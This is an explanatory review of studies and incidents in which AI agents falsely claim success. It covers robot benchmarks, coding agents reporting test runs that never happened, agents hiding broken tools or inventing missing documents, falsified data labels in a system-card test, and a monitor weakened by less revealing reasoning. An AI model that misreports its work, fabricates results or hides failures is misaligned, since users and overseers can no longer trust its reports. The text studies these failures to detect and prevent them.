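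An agent can score zero even if it attempted the task. In one group of tasks, it only has to point at a named object in the image and then report. Pointing at the wrong object probably leaves the score at zero, but the next image looks the same whether the choice was right or wrong. An agent that mistakenly claims success therefore could not have discovered its error from that image.

The same tasks may explain part of InternVL's failure to stop, because an agent that waits for the picture to confirm its choice will run out of its five steps. InternVL pointed at the right object in 79 percent of these episodes but also reported correctly in only 16 percent. These tasks account for 79 of the 225 goals that it reached without a correct report. In other tasks, the result was visible, but InternVL mostly kept moving around the house after reaching a goal.

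Agents that reported correctly did so soon after reaching the goal, with each model averaging between 0.9 and 1.9 steps. In many episodes, InternVL therefore either never detected that it had finished or detected this but didn't report it, rather than just detecting success a little too late.

Another group of tasks tests whether the agent can read an image correctly. The agent starts with an object in view and has to report whether it is on or off, or open or closed. In one episode, given the same starting image of a closed microwave, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reported "closed", while Doubao reported "open". Across all these tasks, GPT-5.4 ended with the object observable in 92.8 percent of episodes and reported its state correctly in 72.0 percent. The agent had the evidence in view, so these errors mean that it either didn't use the evidence or couldn't interpret it.

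Some errors in VIGIL concern the form of the report. The model RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on these tasks because it answered only "success" or "fail" and never named a state. When the task is to open something, the rules expect "success" and reject "open". Only 302 of GPT-5.4's 540 false reports claimed success, so the total overstates how often it falsely claimed to have finished.

Thinking made Qwen3-VL-32B report success more often. It reached fewer goals in thinking mode, but its correct reports rose from 189 to 264. Its false reports also rose, from 153 to 260, so thinking did not make its reports more accurate.

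The standard prompt warns agents not to report success just because the scene looks plausible. Removing this two-sentence warning changed B by at most 4.8 percentage points in any of 20 openly available model configurations. Repeating the whole test with the standard prompt also changed little. The patterns are therefore stable, although Chen and colleagues ran the commercial models only once. The test covers only simulated houses, and it requires agents to report, which may expose errors that a simple stop command would hide. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

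### Telling the agent when a move fails

An agent that keeps walking into a table may run out of steps before it has anything to report. To test whether such problems explained the bad reports, Chen and colleagues gave ten models two extra signals after each action, neither of which revealed whether the task was complete. One indicated that the object the agent was trying to use was more than 1.5 metres away, and the other that something had blocked the agent's path. Physical robots get similar information from their joints and motor controllers.

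The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points. "False reports" includes reports with a wrong status other than "success".

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −15.8 |
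| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | +4.0 | +1.4 | +4.1 | −5.0 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The top four models correctly reported nearly every additional goal they reached. They also wasted fewer steps. With the signals, Qwen3.6-27B repeated an identical interaction 0.7 times per episode, down from 3.6. Its B rose more than its W, probably because it now had steps left to report goals it had already been reaching.

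The other six models gained little. InternVL ran into obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it did not reach more goals and still failed to report in about two thirds of episodes. Chen and colleagues conclude that better feedback about actions helps only models whose reports already depend on what they have achieved.

This fits InternVL, but the evidence is weaker for the rest. Most of the six also reached few additional goals, so they had little new success to report. The four that gained most were already the best at reaching goals, and general ability may explain both results. Doubao, one of the four, had made more false reports of success than GPT-5.4.

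The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 may also hide an improvement. Its false reports fell by 23 points, but missing reports and correct reports of success rose by a combined 9.4 points. The other 13.6 points must have gone to honest failures or to episodes that ended after too many invalid commands. If most went to honest failures, the signals made this model's reports considerably more truthful, an improvement that B could not measure.

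### Thirteen ways to control the same robot

VIGIL's agents all use the same controls. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varies only the controls, keeping the robot, cameras and tasks the same. Its 30 tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, setting up dominoes, finding a hidden egg and folding a T-shirt.

An agent can command the robot in six ways: by joint angles, relative movements, fixed-size steps, target positions, points in the image, or whole operations such as "pick" and "place". It either gives one command per reply for each arm or writes a short Python program that combines several commands. These options make 12 interfaces, and a thirteenth lets the agent choose among them.

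Bai and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent completed 1,950 simulated episodes, 150 with each interface. Claude Code's success rate ranged from 45 percent, when it moved in fixed steps with one command per reply, to 81 percent, when it wrote programs of relative movements. Codex's success rate ranged from 64 to 81 percent. Averaged over all the interfaces, the two agents' success rates differed by about two percentage points.

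An episode ends when the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of replies or time. Reaching the goal does not end it, and the agent never sees the scorer's result. Bai and colleagues compared agents' claims with the outcomes in one episode for each combination of task and interface, a total of 390 episodes per agent.

Claude Code declared completion in 94.6 percent of these episodes and Codex in 91.8 percent. Claude Code declared completion in 96 of its 117 failed episodes (82.1 percent), and Codex in 78 of its 110 (70.9 percent). Overall, 26 percent of Claude Code's completion claims and 22 percent of Codex's were false.

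### Failures that a fresh judge could see

After every reply that moved an arm, the agent automatically received new images from all its cameras. Bai and colleagues could therefore test whether the agent already had evidence of its failure. They gave GPT-6 Astra, acting as a fresh judge, the task's instruction and the last images the agent had received before it declared completion, but none of the agent's earlier work or its account of that work.

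The judge recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. It also accepted 95.4 percent of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7 percent of Codex's, so it was not simply rejecting most claims. Where the failure was visible, Claude Code had made its claim without asking for another look in 69.7 percent of cases, and Codex in 92.1 percent.

The agents already had these images but did not use the evidence in them. For Codex, the judge was the same model as the agent. The model could recognise the failure when asked directly about a few pictures, but it did not do so at the end of its own work. For Claude Code, the judge was a different model, so some of the difference may come from the judge's better vision.

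In one episode, Codex had to arrange dominoes so that a released pendulum would topple them onto a bell. It declared the task complete, although its closing message mentioned that "one blue domino fell during handling". The judge concluded that the fallen domino broke the chain. Codex did not infer from the fallen domino that the task had failed, though a careful reader of its message could have.

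The visible share of false claims would probably be lower on the full set of 30 tasks, because Bai and colleagues left out seven, mainly those whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as whether the robot played the right tune. The sample is also small. The published percentages are consistent with 47 false claims by each agent, of which the judge recognised 33 from one agent and 38 from the other.

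Other tests of visual judges gave worse results. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. The same calculation gives about 0.83 and 0.90 for the judge in RUIBench, but that judge was a newer model judging tasks chosen because their outcome was visible.

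The models in FailBench tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. More reasoning did not correct this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones. Cropping the image to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points. Looking again therefore helps most when the failure is easy to see.

### Why checking each action changed little

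Many robot tasks consist of picking things up and putting them down, so Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement. The checks use only camera and robot readings available during the run. Their results matched human labels for 97.3 percent of grasps and 80.0 percent of placements.

The experiment compared no checks, checks that told the agent about a failed action, and checks that also triggered a retry. Each version ran on 60 episodes. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

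| Version | Successful episodes | Failed episodes | Failures that the agent called complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Report failed actions | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Report and retry | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The number of false claims barely changed with the checks. The percentage fell in the last row because more episodes failed, so the drop is not evidence that the checks made the agent more honest. With only 60 episodes per version, the fall from 44 successes to 40 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the checks helped.

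One reason is that detecting a bad grasp did not help the robot much, since only 2 of 32 corrections recovered the grasp. The main reason is that every action can succeed while the task fails. A robot can place each domino exactly where the agent asked and still leave a gap that breaks the chain. It can also pick up the wrong object and put it in the right basket. The check misses these errors because it only confirms that the robot carried out the command, and the command itself was wrong. A service agent has the same problem when it books the wrong flight and then finds that flight in the database.

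A check of the whole task would be based on the instruction. For the dominoes, it would test whether an unbroken chain leads from the pendulum to the bell. The fresh judge made this kind of check, which may be why it caught errors that the checks on actions could not. Bai and colleagues did not give the agent such a judge's verdict during an episode, so they do not show how many failures the agent could have repaired with it.

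### Programs in simulation and on a real arm

By writing programs, Claude Code raised its average success rate in simulation from 64 to 75 percent and cut its median number of replies from 30 to 12. Each reply takes eight simulated seconds, during which the arm holds still but other objects can keep moving. A program also gives the agent fewer chances to lose track of its plan.

Bai and colleagues separated the benefit of combining actions from the benefit of looking between them by comparing three ways of using the same commands, with 90 episodes for each.

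| Claude Code's method | Success | Failed episodes | Failures that it called complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command per reply | 57.8% | 38 | 27 (71.1%) |
| Sequence of commands, no looking in between | 65.6% | 31 | 24 (77.4%) |
| Program that can look and adjust | 75.6% | 22 | 19 (86.4%) |

About eight points of the improvement came from combining commands, and another ten came from observing between them. The number of false claims fell from 27 to 19, but the share of failures that ended in one rose. Programs prevented many failures, but the agent still rarely recognised those that remained.

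Codex gained less from programs, about three points in the main experiment. Its programs contained an average of 0.9 actions, compared with 3.3 for Claude Code's. Only 8 percent of Codex's programs included an observation of the scene after acting, compared with 54 percent of Claude Code's.

The researchers then ran five of the tasks on a real robot arm, with five layouts per task. This gave 650 episodes across the two agents and 13 interfaces. A human operator judged the results.

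| Success | Claude Code, simulation | Claude Code, real arm | Codex, simulation | Codex, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command per reply | 66.7% | 42.0% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Programs | 90.0% | 36.0% | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Free choice | 100.0% | 44.0% | 100.0% | 44.0% |

Claude Code's programs went from leading by 23 percentage points to trailing by 6. They succeeded in 54 of 150 episodes, compared with 63 of 150, a difference that could be chance. The loss of the lead is less likely to be chance, although the simulated figures for the two forms come from only 30 episodes each. The 100 percent scores for free choice are based on five episodes per agent.

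The likely cause is that errors build up between looks. On the real arm, objects slip in the gripper, and the two cameras' estimates of an object's position sometimes differ by up to 1.5 centimetres. If a program calculates three positions at the start and then places three objects, its initial errors carry through all three placements. In one run, Claude Code placed three dominoes this way without checking their spacing, then wrongly declared the task complete. In successful runs, the agent often placed one object, inspected it and nudged it into position. Relative movement commands, which suit such small corrections, worked best for both agents on the real arm.

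Programs can also check the camera as they run. When the agents had to touch a moving target in a game of Simon Says, Codex succeeded in all five layouts with programs that tracked the target through the camera. An agent that had to write a new reply after each image would have been too slow. How often an agent observes therefore seems to matter more than whether it sends its commands in a program. RUIBench gives false-claim rates only for simulation, so it does not show whether agents judge their own success better or worse on a real robot.

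### When the picture is too coarse

Folding a T-shirt was one of the RUIBench tasks that almost no interface made easy. A two-centimetre misalignment in the fold spans only about eight pixels in the head camera's image. Wrinkles and small errors in finding the edge could hide it, and a judge that looked at the same image again would get no more detail.

The robot also had wrist cameras, and the agent had a zoom tool. A closer view might have shown the misalignment, in which case the agent didn't look for evidence it could have found. It may also be that no camera position would have shown it. Bai and colleagues did not test which explanation was correct, and they left the task out of the judge's analysis because neither agent completed it in the episodes concerned.

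Taking more pictures from the same place may not help a robot judge whether a task is done. In RUIBench's simulator, the error in measured depth stays the same for a given viewpoint, so repeated measurements do not average it out. A different camera angle provides evidence that is more independent.

*World Action Agent* (2026), a study of robot control by vision-language models, reports that an agent judged its gripper to be around a pudding box, while the side view showed that the box was not between the fingers. The agent closed the gripper on nothing and realised this at the next observation. In another run, the same system released a bowl near the edge of a plate and continued to call the bowl centred.

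A robot can detect an empty grasp more easily than a misplaced bowl because it can measure whether its fingers have closed completely, which means there is nothing between them. No comparable measurement shows whether a bowl is in the middle of a plate. FailBench found a similar difference when models judged success from video. Their accuracy was close to perfect when success depended on which object had moved, but close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. No model exceeded 0.60 accuracy on assembly tasks of this kind.

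### Runs that end without a claim

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates of false claims. Its agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks and hanging up a mug. Nine combinations of model and harness each made three attempts at every task, 675 in total. To finish, an agent calls a "done" function and states whether it succeeded.

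In 74 of the 491 failed attempts (15 percent), the agent falsely claimed success. But 345 ended without any claim, nearly always because the agent had run out of tool calls or time. In the 146 failed attempts where the agent did state an outcome, it claimed success about half the time.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
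| Claude Opus 5, researchers' own harness | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| All nine combinations | 491 | 74 | 72 | 345 |

Lyu and colleagues warn against treating a missing claim as a judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim in 75 attempts, the fewest of any model, but it made no claim in 70 of them, so its result is almost no evidence of how well it recognises failure. Gemini 3.6 Flash looks much worse, with 19 false claims, partly because it stated an outcome more often, in 37 attempts.

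The harness also affects these figures. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 34 percent of its failures with the researchers' harness and 27 percent with Claude Code, where more attempts hit a limit before the agent stated an outcome. Among failures with a stated outcome, the rate was 48 percent with both harnesses. In three of the Claude Code attempts that hit a limit, the agent had already succeeded but kept going, as InternVL often did in VIGIL.

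GPT-6 Astra's results vary even more between benchmarks. It falsely claimed success in 15 percent of its failures in CodeActionBench and 71 percent in RUIBench, although it ran in a version of Codex in both. *ICLWorld* (2026), which tests whether agents can learn a rule from examples and apply it, found a rate of 24 percent on robot tasks. In the other 76 percent of failures, GPT-6 Astra gave up. In one run, it had to load four blocks into a box in a certain order. After several failed attempts to get the first block into place, it stopped and reported that it could not correct the block's position.

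The kind of failure may explain much of this variation. A block stuck at an angle is easy to see and stops the agent from continuing. But several RUIBench tasks have rules about how to reach the goal, such as lifting only one shell to find a coin, and an agent that breaks a rule can still finish with a scene that looks right. The studies also used different prompts and ways of ending a run, and CodeActionBench's figure comes from only 20 failures, with a single fixed layout per task. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so a model's false-claim rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to how it will report elsewhere.

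A test's design can determine in advance that any claim of success is false. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six models in 1,800 simulated episodes that stopped automatically as soon as the checker detected success. An agent could therefore declare completion only while the checker had not detected success. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. It put in the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup, then declared the task done with the soup still on the table. Its prompt included an instruction to declare success only when the latest observation clearly showed the requested result.

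This setup reveals premature claims but not agents that fail to stop after succeeding. It also depends heavily on the checker, which can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of such checkers, describes some that accept a robot merely passing through the right position and others that reject a valid way of completing the task. If a checker rejects finished work, an agent that correctly says it has finished will be counted as making a false claim.

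## Coding agents that report checks they never ran

A coding agent can check its work far more easily than a robot can. It can list the files in a folder, run a test suite and read the results as exact text, often within seconds. Some agents still report that tests passed when they ran none, or when the tests they ran failed.

### What counts as hallucinated verification

An agent's statement "I ran the test suite and all 12 tests passed" is a hallucinated verification if the record of the run contains no call that ran the tests, or if the call returned a different result. This is true even if the code works.

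The same sentence can mislead a user for other reasons. The agent may have run a real check that tests too little, such as a test suite with no test for the new feature. Or it may have correctly read misleading output from a tool. *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, a 2026 thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes how an agent's commands fail silently or hang if the folder they run in has disappeared, with no message telling the agent that the folder is gone.

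An agent may also misreport knowingly. The same report can be both knowing misreporting and hallucinated verification, because the first term concerns what the agent knew and the second concerns what the record contains. The table shows the evidence that would identify each case.

| Case | Record of tool calls | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated verification | No such check, or a different result | None |
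| Check that tests too little | The check ran and returned the reported result | A broader check that fails |
| Misleading tool | The check ran and returned the reported result | The same check by another route, with a different result |
| Knowing misreport | Usually contradicts the report | The agent's reasoning, or a change in its reports when its incentives change |

An agent can also report a real test result for the wrong version of the code. It may run the tests, see them pass, edit the code again, and then report that the finished version passes. This is still a hallucinated verification, because no test ran on that version.

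*Beyond fabrication* (2026) similarly distinguishes two errors in scientific papers written by AI agents, reporting numbers that no experiment produced and reporting real numbers for the wrong experiment. It cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which about 80 percent of the inspected cases had fabricated or invalidated results, but adds that no study has measured how common each error is. In coding, a search of the record for "tests passed" would catch an invented result but not an outdated one.

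### Passing tests for a file that was not there

Antigravity is Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. On 15 May 2026, a user posted *Antigravity bug* (2026) on Google's developer forum, describing a session with the model Gemini 3 Flash. The post is one user's account, and Google had not replied in the thread a day later.

The agent had proposed changes to seven files, including a new 120-line test file and a new 43-line test script. Antigravity displayed the proposals, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then reported that it had implemented and verified the feature and that the tests had "completed with 100% success". It included what looked like the output of a test run, with a tick beside each of three named tests.

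The user then searched the whole machine and found neither of the new files. The project's version history had no record of them either. The search command discarded its error messages, so a folder it could not open would have looked the same as a folder with no match. But the user also checked for each file at its expected location and found nothing.

The user's claim that none of the seven changes reached the disk may be too strong. In a later account, which the user quotes in full, the agent mentions that the user had found uncommitted edits to one of the seven files. Those edits do not explain the test results, which came from a missing file.

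When the user asked what had happened, the agent gave explanations that don't fit together:

- It said that it had run the tests before the user accepted the files, and had written a successful result in place of the "file not found" error. In that case it had the evidence of failure and did not use it.
- It said that it had found one component through a "hallucinated" file listing. In that case it never made the check.
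- It said that it did not know why its commands had produced "successful" output for files that did not exist. In that case the tool may have misled it.

A log of the tool calls would show which explanation is right, but the user's report does not include one for this session. The agent's account is a poor substitute because it came after the user had pointed out the missing files and asked for a reason, and a language model can write a plausible reason without access to the real cause. *Beyond fabrication* cites earlier research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect how they had reached their answers. The agent's remark about timing also does not explain the main problem, which is that the files were still missing after the user had accepted them.

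The agent may have had a good reason to believe that it had written the files. By its account, the writing tool returned "Created file" when it had only prepared a proposal for the user to approve. If so, the message didn't show that the file was on the disk. Checking the disk after the user clicked "Accept all", for example by listing the two new files, would have exposed the problem with almost no effort.

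The user describes two earlier false reports within five days. In one, the agent reported a service as active while it was stuck restarting. In the other, three of the six documents it said it had written were empty outlines. The user suspects long sessions make such failures more likely, because an earlier request ended when the model exceeded its output limit after about 44 minutes of thinking. These three cases from one user can't test that suspicion.

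### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, lost files while using Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Gupta had asked the agent to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. Gupta posted an account and a transcript on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Slashdot and the AI Incident Database repeat parts of the account.

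1. The agent issued a command to create the folder. It later said that this command had "likely failed silently".
2. It began moving files to the folder's address. If the destination does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead, as Gupta's analysis in the AI Incident Database explains. The first file therefore took the name intended for the folder.
3. Each later command gave another file the same name and overwrote the one before it. Only the last file survived.
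4. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched for a folder that had never existed, then admitted that it had lost the data.

Checking the files is most useful just before a step that the agent can't undo. Listing the parent folder after the first step would have shown that the new folder was missing. Listing it after the first move would have shown a file where the folder should have been, before anything was lost. After the second move, a listing would have revealed the error but could not have recovered the overwritten file.

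The published accounts describe the agent skipping a check, not falsely reporting one. A file listing would have provided the missing evidence. The agent wrote its explanation, that the first command failed silently, after the loss, so it warrants the same caution as the explanations in the Antigravity case.

### What agents do when a tool is broken

These incidents show that false reports happen, but researchers need controlled tests to measure how often. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that involved reading, searching for or downloading documents. The researchers blocked each task in one of five ways and removed any wording that pressed the agent to succeed or warned it against making things up. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether the agent's final message disclosed the problem.

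The published percentages imply 40 tasks of each type. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the agent hid the problem.

| Obstacle | What counted as hiding it | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the attached file is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The attached file lacks the necessary information | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
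| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is readable | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The document to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the download tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the original. They did so in 22 percent of runs without a download tool and 45 percent of runs where the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues did not count a run if the message or the file gave any hint that the content was invented. Checking only that the file existed would not have exposed the fabrication. Some agents then read and analysed the documents they had invented.

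Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but their formal definition requires only that the final report make the run look more successful than it was. An agent that honestly misunderstood an error would meet that definition. They also quote logs in which a line such as "Dose found: None" is followed by a confidently stated dose, as proof that agents knew they lacked the information. Such lines look like the output of a search script, so they show that the evidence was available to the agent, but not that the agent had noticed it.

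The instructions for many of the file-reading tasks also left agents little room to report a problem, because they required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of runs that hid the problem fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2, and from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for GLM-4.5. A large part of the measured concealment therefore came from following the required format. This matters in practice because developers often impose such formats to make an agent's output easier for other software to read.

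Telling the agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything abnormal, reduced concealment from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. The instruction gave them no new information about the files, so in many of the original runs they must have had enough evidence to report the failure but left it out.

Guo and colleagues' rates are much higher than the rate Zhu and colleagues found in newer models, which falsely claimed success in 22.8 percent of replies after a visible tool failure. The two studies counted different things. In Guo and colleagues' test, an agent fails if it gives an answer without mentioning the broken tool, even if it never claims to have read the file. The models in that test also date from 2025 or earlier.

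One of them, GPT-5, reported the problem every time the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's measures against deception, which used similar situations, including sabotaged tools and impossible instructions. OpenAI describes these measures in GPT-5's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. But GPT-5 still hid the failure in 62.5 percent of runs with a broken reading tool and 72.5 percent of runs without a download tool, so any benefit did not extend to all of these closely related tasks.

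### False claims of work in newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes two tests of this kind. One measures how often a model's final message misrepresents its coding work, for instance by claiming that it completed an action, ran a check or is still working when this is false. The other gives the model a question that normally requires a web search, disables the search tool, and measures how often the model fails to mention that the tool was unavailable.

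| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate compared with GPT-6 Astra's | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate compared with GPT-6 Sol's | GPT-5.6 Luna's rate compared with GPT-6 Luna's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements about coding work | 4 times as high | nearly 8 times | more than 3 times |
| Missing search tool not mentioned | 10 times as high | nearly 16 times | nearly 3 times |

All the new models improved on their predecessors at the highest reasoning setting, but a ratio does not show how common the behaviour is. A fourfold reduction could mean a fall from 40 to 10 percent or from 0.4 to 0.1 percent. OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so the rates do not estimate how often users encounter it. It also changed the tests slightly before running GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so the first column is not strictly comparable with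 the others. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had each model produce the final turn. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence or success, in 13.6 percent of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover many kinds of misbehaviour, not just invented checks.

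The fall may also overstate the improvement. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI found in other tests that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than its predecessor's. If a model skips a test but doesn't mention this in its reasoning, the monitor is less likely to catch it. Comparing the final message with the tool calls would avoid this problem.

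In one test described in the card, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, GPT-6 Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate there would have been about 34, so the explanation seems to have changed the model's behaviour. That would be hard to explain if the false labels were simple errors, so they were probably not mistakes.

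When asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo cautions that the low rates it measured are weak evidence of how the model generally behaves, because in 41 to 51 percent of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, the model wrote that it was probably being tested.

### Proposed causes

Guo and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to produce answers that look helpful and complete, so models keep producing them when a tool fails. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that reads only the final message can't distinguish a real test run from an invented one, so it gives both the same score, and it may give a lower score to an honest "I could not run the tests".

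Halstead and Westover make a version of this argument about o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. They asked it to work through a program exactly as written, which it could not do. They report that the model often falsely claimed to have done the work when given requests like this, and that its reasoning often revealed an intention to deceive. They argue that a grader that couldn't see the reasoning would favour such claims, but they also propose other explanations and experiments to distinguish between the explanations.

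Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that beliefs about a grader can affect honesty. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that did not include safety training, and made two copies of each. They used invented articles and reports to train one copy to believe that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained the other copy to believe the reverse.

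The measured gap is how often the first copy shows the behaviour minus how often the second does. For example, if the first copy writes loops in a particular style 80 percent of the time and the second does so 30 percent of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the other authority and near zero for one that ignored both.

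Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete the coding task only with that tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version of o3 was much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, while beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early version.

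This supports one step of the argument, that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. It doesn't show that graders have rewarded invented checks, since neither test involved an invented check. The models also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. *EnvOpt* describes one case in which a false delivery report earned the same reward as an honest one, which shows how a grader could reward an invented check.

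More direct evidence supports a simpler cause, that the instructions leave no natural place to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the obstacles the same, agents concealed failures less often. Removing the second task, which followed the download, also reduced unreported download failures from 90 to 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, but only from 62.5 to 60 percent for GLM-4.5. The share of runs with an invented document did not fall for any of the three models tested, so the lack of a place to report failure can't explain that behaviour.

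### Giving the agent a way to report failure

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a tool that an agent could call to report that it had failed. In their slides, they report one set of results and do not name the model.

| Obstacle | Problem hidden, without the tool | Problem hidden, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reading tool | 92.5% | 25.0% |
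| File lacks the information | 90.0% | 67.5% |
| Similar file available | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| No download tool | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Document does not exist | 82.5% | 50.0% |

The reporting tool helped most when the reading tool was broken, perhaps because an error message makes the failure obvious. An agent that has found a similar file may not treat that as a failure. In cases where the real document did not exist, the rate of invented documents also fell, from 62.5 to 27.5 percent.

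The slides also show the rate of invented answers rising from 97 to 100 percent with the tool when the document did not exist. But the numbers fit a rate calculated only over runs in which the agent had not reported the problem. If so, the tool reduced invented answers from 32 of 40 tasks to 20 of 40.

### Checks that the harness can make

A reporting tool depends on the agent choosing to use it, but a harness can also collect evidence itself. The measures below are based on how the software works and what went wrong in the incidents. Guo and colleagues tested instructions and a reporting tool, not these measures, so their results do not show how much the measures would help.

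When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. If the harness includes the exit code in each result, the agent can distinguish a command that failed without printing anything from one that worked. If the command to create Gupta's folder failed, it should have returned a nonzero code, and the harness could have blocked the moves that depended on it. The moves would probably have returned zero, because renaming a file is a normal use of the move command.

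Exit codes can mislead too. Agents often pass a long test log through a second command that keeps only the last few lines. Many shells then return the second command's exit code, which is zero even if the tests failed. The harness has to set the shell to return the failing exit code instead.

*Marked truncation.* A harness that shortens a long output can insert a line stating how much it removed and how to retrieve it. The agent then knows it hasn't seen everything, unlike the agents that mistook half a table for the whole. Keeping the end of the output also helps, because test programs usually print their summary last.

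Before accepting an agent's claim that the tests pass, a program can search the harness's log for a test command that ran after the last edit, exited with code zero and executed at least one test. This check would catch both invented results and real results from an earlier version of the code. It would have caught the Antigravity report unless the command tool itself had returned false output. The program has to use the harness's log because the output that the Antigravity agent pasted into its report looked like a real log.

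The Antigravity user proposed that "Accept all" return a list of which changes succeeded and which failed, and that the agent be required to check this list before describing the work as complete. This would correct the misleading "Created file" message at its source.

A passing test may cover only one small piece of the code. An end-to-end test uses the finished program as a customer would, for example by filling in an order form on a web page, and then checks that the order is in the database. If the harness keeps the list of features and marks one as done only after such a test passes, the agent can't get it marked as done by claiming that it works or by passing a narrower test. End-to-end tests are slower, and someone still has to write one that reflects what the user asked for.

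Requiring an agent to pass a test before it can finish can encourage another kind of false success, because the agent may alter the test or write code that passes it without doing the job. Guo and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, which checks for these shortcuts with coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A harness that requires proof of success therefore also needs to let the agent report that it is stuck and prevent it from editing the tests.

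## Lost responses and repeated actions

Agents can also conclude that an action failed when it worked, and they then tend to repeat it. Square, a payment company, gives an example in its developer documentation. A program asks Square to take a payment, and Square does, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The program doesn't know whether the payment went through, so it sends the request again and charges the customer twice.

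### How an action and its response come apart

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the effect channel, through which a tool call changes the environment, from the response channel, through which the agent learns about the change. They describe four ways in which the two can disagree:

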